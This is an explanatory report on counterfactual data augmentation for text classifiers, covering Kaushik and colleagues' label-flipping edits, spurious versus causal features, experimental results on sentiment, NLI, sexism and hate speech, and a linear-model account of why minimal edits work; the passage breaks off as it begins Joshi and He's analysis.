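# Why counterfactual data augmentation can hurt

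## What counterfactual data augmentation is

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited examples to a text classifier's training data. An editor takes a labeled example, changes it just enough that a different label becomes correct, and adds the changed copy under its new label. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying on words that only correlate with a label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) proposed the method in this form for film reviews and sentence pairs, and later experiments have often reused its data.

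Later results have been mixed. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech with and without such edits. Training on the edits lowered scores on test data from the same source as the training data but raised them on data from other sources. The added data can also hurt a model if an edit leaves the original label correct or changes the wrong words.

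### Classifiers and the features they pick up

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a film review "positive" or "negative". A training procedure adjusts the program on labelled examples until its outputs mostly match the labels, and the program can come to rely on any regularity in the words that improves the match.

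Some of these regularities are part of the task, and others are accidents of how the data was collected. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight, on reviews from the film site IMDb, "horror" was among the words that counted most heavily towards "negative" and "romantic" was among those that counted towards "positive". But people also use the word "horror" when they praise a good horror film.

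A *spurious feature* is a part of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A *causal feature*, which some papers call a "robust" or "core" feature, is a part whose relation to the label holds across settings, such as the words in which a reviewer gives a verdict. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish the two by imagining that the feature changes while everything else stays the same, and asking whether the label still applies. A hostile review of a horror film would still be hostile if the film were a romance, so genre is a spurious feature. Statistics alone cannot distinguish the two kinds, because "dreadful" and "horror" both predict a negative label in the data. Only someone who knows what sentiment is can tell which word should count.

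The difference appears in testing. *In-domain* test data come from the same source as the training data and share its accidental correlations, so relying on "horror" helps a classifier. *Out-of-domain* test data are for the same task but come from another source. Kaushik and colleagues trained on IMDb reviews and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, where a film's genre doesn't help.

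### Three instructions to the editor

Kaushik and colleagues gave each editor a review and a target label opposite to the review's own. They asked the editor to revise the review to fit the target label, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. A *minimal edit* changes only what the target label requires. A *counterfactual* is a copy edited under all three instructions, and the *original example* is the text before editing.

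One reviewer described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, and left everything else as it was, including "sports movie". The training set now has two nearly identical reviews of a sports film, one labeled negative and the other positive.

A review can have more than one "minimal" edit. Editors swapped adjectives, put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or recast a fact as a hope, changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that is "supposed to be fantastic". Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues compared their edits. On average, both workers had changed only 25.5% of the positions in the text that either had changed. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and 16.2% for the longest ones. A long review expresses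 its verdict in many places, and an editor has to choose which to change.

Research on explaining classifiers uses "counterfactual" differently, to mean the smallest edit that changes a model's *prediction*. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an optimisation problem: given a text *x* and a trained model *f*, find the text *c* that minimises dist(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) = *y*′, where dist measures the size of the change and *y*′ is the desired prediction. The formula doesn't include the correct label of *c*. If *f* relies on genre, replacing "horror" with "romantic" in a negative review might be enough to make it predict "positive". That edit would help explain *f*, but "positive" would be the wrong label for a training example, because the reviewer still dislikes the film. In this report, a counterfactual is an edit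 meant to change the correct label, whatever any model predicts.

### Natural language inference

The other task in the 2019 experiments is natural language inference (NLI), which is judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each input is a pair, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and its label is entailment, contradiction or neutral.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs built from photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the same photo ("There are animals outdoors", an entailment), one possibly true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick", neutral), and one definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch", a contradiction). The last is a contradiction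 only because both sentences are assumed to describe the same scene. Otherwise, the pets on the couch could be different animals somewhere else.

Even with this convention, people sometimes disagree about the right label. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for about a tenth of the pairs. All five labels agreed for 58% of these pairs, and for 2% no label got three votes. People may therefore disagree about whether an edit has changed a pair from neutral to entailment.

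In an NLI example from the data of Kaushik and colleagues, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". The editor created a counterfactual by changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. An editor can also change the premise. "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", but changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

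NLI has its own spurious features. In MNLI, a later corpus, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, according to Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) in *UNMASK*. Such a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so they removed suspect features from the text while keeping its meaning, and measured how far the model's prediction moved. They tested BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), two language models that researchers still commonly train as classifiers. On MNLI, BERT depended on nine of ten candidate features and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment, the same procedure found no feature that the models exploited, so the "horror" shortcut of a linear classifier is weak evidence about larger models.

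MNLI also serves as an out-of-domain test for classifiers trained on SNLI. SNLI's premises are all photo captions, while *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes MNLI's as coming from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

### Edits that keep the label

The name "counterfactual data augmentation" is slightly older than the label-flipping method, and it first referred to a method that kept labels the same. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, used that method to reduce gender bias. One of their tasks was to decide which words in a text refer to the same person. For a sentence such as "The doctor ran because he is late", a program made a copy with "she" in place of "he" and kept the correct answer, because the pronoun refers to the doctor either way.

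In symbols, take a training set *D* of texts *x* with labels *y*, and an edit *c*. Lu and colleagues train on

*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*)},

whereas label-flipping augmentation trains on

*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*′)}, with *y*′ ≠ *y*.

The gender swap changes a feature that should not affect the answer, so the label stays the same, while the label flip changes only a feature that should affect the answer, and the label changes with it. A gender swap can be done with a word list, with exceptions for cases like "Queen Elizabeth", and its label is right as long as gender is irrelevant to the task. A label flip needs an editor who understands the task, and if the editor makes a mistake, the training set gains an example with a wrong label.

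Ordinary data augmentation also keeps the label, but it doesn't target a specific feature. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) lists the usual operations: replacing words with synonyms, inserting, swapping or deleting words at random, and back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. According to *Regurgitative Training* (2024), these operations help only if the added noise leaves the label correct. A paraphrase of the hostile sports-film review is another hostile review of a sports film. It shows the classifier another way to phrase a complaint but leaves the link between "sports" and "negative" just as strong.

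From here on, counterfactual data augmentation means the label-flipping kind only.

### How the 2019 datasets came about

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They admitted only U.S. residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. In all, 713 people took part, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

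For sentiment, the researchers started from the IMDb collection, excluded the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the work manageable, and drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review to change its sentiment. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected the roughly 2% that were spam or had not changed the sentiment. This left 60 reviews with no approved revision. For each of the others, they picked one approved revision at random, which gave 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

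The NLI data took more work per example. The researchers sampled 1,750 training pairs from SNLI, and smaller sets for validation and testing. Each pair has one of three labels, so it can be revised to fit either of the other two. Workers made each revision by editing only the premise or only the hypothesis, so a complete set has four counterfactuals for every original.

The NLI edits were also checked differently. Three workers from a separate group checked each pair, and the researchers decided whenever the three disagreed. A pair stayed in the dataset only if all four of its counterfactuals passed, which removed about 9% of the data. The remaining training set had 3,332 pairs with a revised premise and 3,332 with a revised hypothesis, built from about 1,670 originals.

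In pilot runs, a worker needed about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778.14. That is affordable for one study but expensive to do routinely, which is one reason the datasets are small.

Language models can now make these edits more cheaply. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a model with between 7 and 70 billion parameters writes the edit, and a trained classifier such as BERT labels it. If the classifier does not output the target label, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. A classifier's prediction therefore determines whether an edit passes, as in the explanation literature, whereas the 2019 project relied on people who read the text.

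### How many counterfactuals, and in place of what

The *counterfactual share* is the fraction of the training set that consists of counterfactuals. If the set keeps every original and adds *k* counterfactuals for each, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1). Kaushik and colleagues' combined sentiment set has *k* = 1 and a share of 50%, while their combined NLI set has *k* = 4 and a share of 80%. They also mixed the 1,707 revised reviews into about 19,000 originals, for a share of about 8%.

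The number of available edits often determines what share of the training set is counterfactual. For sexism, Sen and colleagues only had edits from sexist to non-sexist, so counterfactuals made up 25% of the training set and all carried the same label. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) reports a share of 20% for some models because certain types of edit were scarce. Differences in share between papers therefore also reflect differences in tasks, labels and editors.

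An experimenter can raise the share of counterfactuals in the training set in two ways. *Adding* counterfactuals while keeping all the originals makes the training set larger. This shows whether the edits are worth paying for if someone already has the originals, but it cannot separate the effect of the edits from the effect of having more data. *Substituting* counterfactuals for some of the originals, as Sen and colleagues did, keeps the size fixed. This shows whether a counterfactual teaches the classifier more than another ordinary example would, and any drop in performance includes the effect of removing those originals.

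The two comparisons can give opposite results on the same data. Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on unedited film reviews. It reached 88.5% accuracy when trained on 1,707 original reviews plus their counterfactuals, compared with 87.4% when trained on those originals alone and 90.2% when trained on a set of originals as large as the combined set.

Another choice is whether a counterfactual is added alongside its original or replaces it. Kaushik and colleagues kept the pairs together and compared them with the same number of unpaired originals. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, swapped the gender in each document with probability 0.5 and kept only one version. They objected that a corpus in which every text appears twice has unnatural statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times. Dropping one version loses little for a gender swap.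 It loses more for a label flip, because the editor was paid to produce the contrast between two nearly identical texts with different labels.

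## How paired edits cancel a spurious correlation

A counterfactual keeps most of the words of its original but has a different label. If the training set contains both texts, each shared word appears equally often under both labels, so only the words the editor changed still predict the label.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 reviews in a training set contain the word "horror", and 80 of them are negative and 20 positive. A classifier that predicts "negative" whenever the word appears will be right on 80% of these reviews. Editors now revise each review to express the opposite sentiment. Genre doesn't determine sentiment, so they keep "horror" every time.

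Suppose also that 40 of the 80 negative reviews contain "awful", and none of the positive ones do. To make those 40 reviews positive, the editors have to delete "awful". They also insert it into 10 of the 20 positive reviews that they turn negative.

| Reviews | "horror": negative | "horror": positive | "awful": negative | "awful": positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
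| Counterfactuals | 20 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the combined set, "horror" predicts nothing, while "awful" is still a perfect sign of a negative review.

Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, shows how these counts affect training. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the review is negative. During training, each review moves the weight of every word it contains by an amount proportional to *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 for a negative review and 0 for a positive one. If all weights start at zero, *p* is ½ for every review. The originals then push the weight of "horror" towards "negative" by 80 × ½ − 20 × ½ = 30 units. In the combined set, the pushes on "horror" are 100 × ½ in each direction and cancel, while "awful" gets a push of 25 units towards "negative". Later in training, *p* differs between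 reviews, so "horror" can still gain some weight if the other words make the classifier err more often in one direction on horror films.

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a 2020 follow-up to the original experiments, notes that the revised horror reviews keep the word "horror" but have the opposite label. Among the revised reviews, "horror" goes with a positive label 80% of the time, so a classifier that sees only these reviews will learn the opposite of the shortcut it would learn from the originals. The two biases cancel only when the classifier trains on both the original and revised reviews.

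Kaushik and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of their linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). "Horror" and "romantic" had large weights whether they trained it on originals alone or on revised reviews alone, and so did words with no obvious sentiment, such as "will", "my" and "minutes". When they trained it on both, these words stopped predicting sentiment. They attribute this to editors never changing such words, but that cannot be true of all of them, because their list includes "even", which is also among the words that editors most often inserted and deleted.

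If an edit changes a spurious feature along with the causal one, the spurious feature no longer appears equally often with each label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that matters, but the rewrite may also change irrelevant features. The method therefore also puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question that neither addresses, and labels each pair a tie. The irrelevant differences then appear in pairs where neither answer is preferred.

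### What happened to accuracy

Kaushik and colleagues tested classifiers on original reviews and on revised ones. A classifier that relies on genre should do well on the kind of review it trained on and badly on the other kind, where genre predicts the wrong label. One of their models was an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a text word by word. Trained on originals, it scored 79.3% on original reviews but only 55.7% on revised ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Trained on revised reviews, it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. Trained on both, it scored 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.7% on originals (81.5% in the paper's results table).

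| Training set | SVM: original | SVM: revised | LSTM: original | LSTM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised reviews | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| Originals only, same total size | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

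*Accuracy in percent on original and revised test reviews.*

The last row separates the effect of the edits from that of a larger training set. Doubling the number of originals raised the LSTM's accuracy on revised reviews by about 4 points, whereas adding the counterfactuals raised it by about 36. BERT's accuracy fell much less than that of the other two models between original and revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had already seen a lot of other text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

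They also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on the rest, which fits either label because the counterfactual contains it too. Even so, the LSTM reached 60.2% on complete reviews and the SVM 57.8%, so the unedited passages carry some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than chance.

High accuracy on both original and edited reviews does not prove that a classifier has stopped using genre. It could learn to recognize edited text, then treat "horror" as a good sign in edited reviews and a bad sign in the rest. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether models could tell original reviews from edited ones, and BERT was right 77.3% of the time. But this strategy would help little on unedited reviews from other sources, where the combined training set still gave higher accuracy than an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons,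 across five models and three sources. On Amazon reviews, BERT rose from 80.0% to 85.1% and the LSTM from 65.9% to 82.7%.

Another of their experiments suggests that cancellation is only part of what happens on the revised test reviews. If editors revise a random fraction *a* of the reviews in the worked example, the probability that a review with "horror" is negative becomes

(80 + 20*a*) / (100 + 100*a*).

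With *a* = 1 this probability is 50%. Kaushik and colleagues also added their 1,707 revised reviews to about 19,000 originals, which makes *a* about 0.09 and the probability 75%, so most of the correlation would remain. Yet the SVM's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%, while its accuracy on originals stayed at 87.8%. The SVM probably also learned words that editors often use, such as "great", "best" and "amazing", which appear in the revised test reviews too.

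Edits can also be generated automatically. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) used statistical matching to find words that were likely to be causal, replaced them with antonyms and reversed the label. A classifier trained only on the original texts lost 10% to 37% in accuracy on counterfactuals written by people. Adding the automatic edits to the training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25% over that classifier, and the new classifier gave less weight to non-causal words.

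### Cancellation in sentence pairs

In NLI, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. On SNLI it does far better, because crowd workers left clues in the hypotheses they wrote. An LSTM that Kaushik and colleagues trained on the hypotheses of 500,000 pairs got 69.0% of the labels right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.7%.

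Editing the premise removes these clues. If a hypothesis is originally labeled "entailment", the editors write one new premise that makes it neutral and another that makes it a contradiction. The same hypothesis then appears once under each of the three labels, so its wording can't predict the label. After training on hypotheses from the combined set of 8,300 pairs, the LSTM scored 44.0% on the original test pairs. Kaushik and colleagues compare this with the 69.0%, but that model had about sixty times as much data. When trained on hypotheses from 8,300 original pairs, the LSTM scored 60.2%, so the drop at equal size is about 16 points.

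Editing the hypothesis removes fewer of the clues, because the editor writes new text and may repeat the habits of the first crowd workers. For instance, "no" was among the words that editors most often inserted to turn an entailment into a contradiction. The LSTM trained only on the 500,000 original hypotheses still scored 53.2% on pairs with a revised hypothesis. On pairs with a revised premise it scored 15.4%, well below chance, because the unchanged hypothesis usually still suggests the original label, which the edit has made wrong.

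BERT, which saw both sentences, also improved on pairs with a revised premise. When it trained on 8,300 original pairs, it scored 44.6% on those pairs and 77.8% on original test pairs. When it trained on the combined set of the same size, it scored 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise and 73.5% on original pairs.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, edited premises to weaken the link between particular phrases and labels. In SNLI's training data, "nobody is" occurs with the label "contradiction" 1,784 times and never with any other label. For pairs that contained such phrases, a language model edited the premise until a different label applied and left the hypothesis unchanged. Two other model calls had to approve the result. In a validation set made of the original and edited pairs, the probability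 of "contradiction" was 0.50 instead of 1.00 given "nobody is", and 0.50 instead of 0.86 given "is sleeping".

Román Jaimes then further trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT already trained on SNLI, on data of this kind. The model's *consistency*, the percentage of original–counterfactual pairs for which it gets both labels right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. A model that uses only the hypothesis must score zero, because it predicts the same label for both examples in a pair.

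### Sentiment, sexism and hate speech

Sen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in other tasks. They replaced half of the originals with their counterfactuals, or a quarter for sexism. Their test sets contained no counterfactuals. The out-of-domain data for sentiment and hate speech were tweets, and the data for sexism were posts from a public competition.

They report macro F1, a score between 0 and 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels, so a classifier can't score well by always choosing the more common label.

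| Task and model | In-domain: originals only | In-domain: with counterfactuals | Out-of-domain: originals only | Out-of-domain: with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
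| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In every row, in-domain scores fell and out-of-domain scores rose, though BERT's out-of-domain gains on sentiment and hate speech were only 0.02 and 0.03. Sen and colleagues also varied the share of counterfactual examples, which changed the size of these effects.

The 20 words with the largest weights for each class in the logistic regressions show what the classifiers had learned. In the sentiment classifier trained on originals, "horror" had a weight of −2.48, the most negative after "bad". In the one trained with counterfactuals, "horror", "romantic", "script" and "minutes" had all dropped out of the top 20, while the weight of "terrible" went from −1.85 to −3.10 and that of "great" from 3.28 to 4.38. The worked example predicts these changes.

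For sexism, the edits could only partly cancel the correlation, because all the counterfactuals were non-sexist. Suppose 8% of sexist posts and 2% of the original non-sexist posts mention football. After augmentation, half of the non-sexist training posts are edited versions of sexist ones. If the editors leave "football" alone, it stays in 8% of those, so the rate among all non-sexist posts rises to 5%. The gap between the two labels shrinks from 6 points to 3. The actual weight of "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25, but the word stayed in the top 20.

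The hate speech weights are harder to interpret. Without counterfactuals, the words that counted most towards "hateful" were "love" and "rude", which must be accidents of the data. With counterfactuals, slurs and the names of groups took their place, including neutral words such as "jewish" and "immigrants". Sen and colleagues count names of groups as core features of hate speech, but they warn that a classifier with such weights may flag people reporting abuse against themselves.

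They also counted how many of the highest-weighted words were causal, and the result depended on how they defined a causal word. When they used published word lists, the classifiers trained with counterfactuals had more causal words near the top. When they instead used words that were frequent in both domains and correlated with the out-of-domain labels, the advantage was much smaller for sentiment and sexism, and partly reversed for hate speech.

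All of this evidence comes from logistic regression. Sen and colleagues tried a similar analysis on BERT and found smaller differences, but they caution against relying on them because such explanations of BERT may be inaccurate. Counts in the data can't show which patterns a model relies on either. In MNLI, the odds of one label were about 10 times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", yet Ravuru and Srivastava found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

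### Why in-domain accuracy can fall

A classifier may score lower in-domain simply because it has stopped using a spurious feature that was predictive there. For example, a classifier might be able to identify the verdict in 90 of 100 new horror reviews from the same site as the training data, but find the other 10, of which 8 are negative, too ambiguous. If it guesses "negative" for every ambiguous horror review, it gets 8 of the 10 right and scores 98% overall. If it ignores genre and guesses at random, it gets about 5 right and scores about 95%. On a site for horror fans, where 8 of the 10 ambiguous reviews are positive, always guessing "negative" scores 92%, while guessing at random still scores about 95%.

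Kaushik and colleagues accepted that there "may be a price to pay" for breaking spurious associations, but thought it might be small. In their sentiment experiments, two of the five models did worse on original reviews when trained on the combined set than when trained on an equal number of originals. BERT dropped 1.7 points and the SVM dropped 1.4, while the other three models gained between 1.1 and 3.7 points.

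The losses in Sen and colleagues' experiments were often larger, and dropping spurious features may not explain all of them. Their classifiers were also trained on fewer unedited texts. Wrong labels among the counterfactuals would lower in-domain scores too, and could do so even while cancellation raised out-of-domain scores. We would expect a classifier that dropped a useful shortcut to score lower in-domain and higher out-of-domain, but this pattern does not show that the whole in-domain loss was necessary.

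In Román Jaimes's experiment, further training on the counterfactuals and their originals alone cut ELECTRA's in-domain accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. When half of the further training data were ordinary SNLI pairs, in-domain accuracy was 88.4% and consistency was still 81.0%, so most of the loss was avoidable. That loss doesn't seem to have come from giving up phrases like "nobody is", because the model could then have regained the accuracy only by relying on them again, which would have lowered its consistency. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. The mix of labels may also have contributed, since the edits turned neutral pairs into other kinds and never created new ones, leaving about one neutral pair in six, compared with one in three in SNLI.

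## The theory of why minimal edits should work

Word counts show how paired edits cancel a correlation, but they don't explain why a classifier relies on a spurious feature when the same text also contains a causal one. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik et al. studied this question with a model small enough to solve by hand.

### One causal and one spurious feature

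In the model, a hidden *confounder* *z*, meaning a common cause, affects both a causal feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂. Only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁,  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂,  *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

*a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers, and *z* and the three *u*'s are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. For a film review, *x*₁ might be the amount of praise, *x*₂ the amount of romantic vocabulary, and *z* the film's budget, if expensive films tend to be both better liked and more romantic. The label is a sentiment score instead of "positive" or "negative", which keeps the mathematics linear.

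Linear regression predicts *y* as *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error. With enough data, the weights are *β*₁ = *a* and *β*₂ = 0. Romance vocabulary correlates with the score, but it adds no information once the regression has the exact amount of praise.

The result changes if the regression only has a noisy measurement of *x*₁. Let *v* be the variance of the measurement noise, and let *V*₀, *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the variances of *z*, *u*₁ and *u*₂. The weights are then

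*β*₁ = *aD* / (*D* + *vS*),  *β*₂ = *abcV*₀*v* / (*D* + *vS*),

where *S* = *c*²*V*₀ + *V*₂ is the variance of *x*₂ and *D* = *V*₀(*b*²*V*₂ + *c*²*V*₁) + *V*₁*V*₂. If all the coefficients and variances except *v* equal 1, this simplifies to *β*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*v*) and *β*₂ = *v*/(3 + 2*v*). With no noise the weights are (1, 0). With a noise variance of 1 they are (0.6, 0.2), and with a noise variance of 4 they are (0.27, 0.36), so the spurious feature now counts for more than the causal one. A noisy measurement leaves some doubt about how much praise the review contains, and romance vocabulary helps to settle it because both depend on the budget.

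Using the spurious feature lowers the error only while its link to the budget holds. With *v* = 1, the weights (0.6, 0.2) give an average squared error of 1.60. The best rule that ignores romance vocabulary puts a weight of 0.67 on praise and has an error of 1.67. If expensive films in another source of reviews avoid romance, so that *c* = −1, the first rule's error rises to 1.92, while the second's stays at 1.67.

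Kaushik and his co-authors argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents text only imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement error, although reviews have no measurement error in the literal sense. For example, a classifier that misses sarcasm measures praise inaccurately even though it receives every word.

### Editing the feature or editing the label

The equations above describe a *causal* reading of the task, in which the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and chooses a label. An editor who rewrites the praise sets *x*₁ by hand. This *intervention* cuts the link from the budget, *z*, to *x*₁, which was the only connection between romance vocabulary and the score. The regression then gives *x*₂ a weight of zero, even if *x*₁ is measured with noise.

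A random intervention would give each review an arbitrary amount of praise. Counterfactual augmentation instead pairs each review with an edited version that has the opposite label, and the amount of praise in each version fits its label. If the labels are coded as *y* and −*y*, each pair contributes *x*₂*y* + *x*₂(−*y*) = 0 to the correlation between the label and a spurious feature *x*₂ that the edit leaves unchanged.

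In the *anticausal* reading, the label produces the text. The reviewer's opinion *y* leads to praise *x*₁. Another hidden attribute, such as the film's genre, leads to the romance vocabulary *x*₂. The confounder affects both the opinion and the genre. The regression uses *x*₂ even with an exact measurement of *x*₁, because praise is an imperfect sign of the reviewer's opinion and genre provides some further evidence.

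| Noise variance on *x*₁ | Causal: weight on *x*₁ | Causal: weight on *x*₂ | Anticausal: weight on *x*₁ | Anticausal: weight on *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Regression weights when all coefficients and all other variances equal 1.*

In this reading, the experimenters intervene on the label. They choose the opposite opinion, and the editor writes the review that the reviewer would have written with that opinion and everything else unchanged. The opinion no longer depends on the confounder, so it no longer correlates with genre, and *x*₂ again gets a weight of zero.

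Both readings predict the same weight, but they require different edits. In the causal reading, the editor can stop once the new label applies. In the anticausal reading, the editor has to change everything that would have been different if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion, which could be most of the text in a long review.

### A test with random words

Researchers can also test the model without any counterfactuals in the training set, by adding noise to one of the features. Noise on the causal feature shifts weight to the spurious one, which should hurt accuracy more out of domain than in domain. Noise on the spurious feature should do the reverse. With *v* = 1 in the causal model, adding noise of variance 4 to the spurious feature *x*₂ lowers its weight from 0.20 to 0.06 and raises the weight on *x*₁ from 0.60 to 0.65.

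*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* treats the words that editors revised in the 1,707 original film reviews as the causal features. The researchers replaced a fraction of these words with random words from the vocabulary, trained classifiers on the altered reviews, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. They then did the same with the words the editors had left alone. The table gives the results for replacing all the revised words or all the unrevised words.

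| Model and test data | No noise | Revised words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| SVM, revised IMDb reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 |
| LSTM, IMDb | 81.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 71.2 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
| LSTM, revised IMDb reviews | 49.4 | 29.7 | 66.1 |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
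| BERT, revised IMDb reviews | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |

*Accuracy in percent after training on original reviews with random words in place of some of the text.*

The SVM's results matched the model's predictions. Replacing the revised words lowered its accuracy by 11 points on IMDb and 28.4 on Yelp (the paper's text gives 28.7). Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. An SVM trained on the same reviews reached only 80.0% in the 2019 experiments, so the changes within this test are more informative than the starting accuracy.

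The results on revised reviews are more direct evidence that the noise changed what the classifiers relied on. Random guessing would score 50%, but the SVM scored 17.1% after training on reviews in which random words replaced the revised words. It must have learned from the surrounding text, which the editors left in place and which still suggested the old label. Some of that text may be genre vocabulary, and some may be opinions that the editors missed.

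BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing the unrevised words lowered its accuracy by 16.1 points in-domain, on IMDb, and also lowered it out-of-domain, by 13.6 points on Yelp and 17.7 on tweets. Most words in a review are unrevised, so replacing them turned most of each training text into gibberish, which may harm a model pretrained on fluent text. When only a tenth of the unrevised words were replaced, BERT gained 1.7 points on Yelp and 2.4 on Amazon reviews but lost 1.8 on tweets.

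For NLI, the researchers trained BERT on SNLI pairs in which people had marked at least ten words as reasons for the label. No neutral pairs met this condition, so the model only had to distinguish entailment from contradiction. Replacing the marked words with noise lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9% in-domain and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on four other test sets. Replacing the unmarked words lowered it by 6.2 points in-domain and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other sets. Noise on marked words had a larger effect partly because many of these pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so it is more useful to compare the drops within each treatment. Noise on marked words lowered accuracy more out-of-domain than in-domain, while noise on unmarked words lowered it less out-of-domain.

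The researchers also repeated the test on the SVM, this time treating as "causal" the words to which an LSTM's attention mechanism gave the most weight. Replacing these words lowered the SVM's score by 4.2 points on IMDb and 4.0 on Yelp, and replacing the rest lowered it by 10.5 and 5.5. Neither treatment reproduced the pattern found with the human edits. This suggests that the editors had identified something that the attention weights did not capture, although it does not show that every word the editors changed was causal or that every word they left was spurious.

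Kaushik and his co-authors call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that text is messier than a model with a few neatly separated variables. They also point out that a spurious feature can still be predictive out-of-domain. Associations between genre and sentiment in book reviews might be useless for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. A classifier that drops them could then do worse on audiobooks as well as on books.

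### How far an edit should move a text

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a similar linear model to derive the ideal edit. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given *y*, the causal features *x*ᵣ and the spurious features *x*ₛ are each normally distributed, with means *yμ*ᵣ and *yμ*ₛ.

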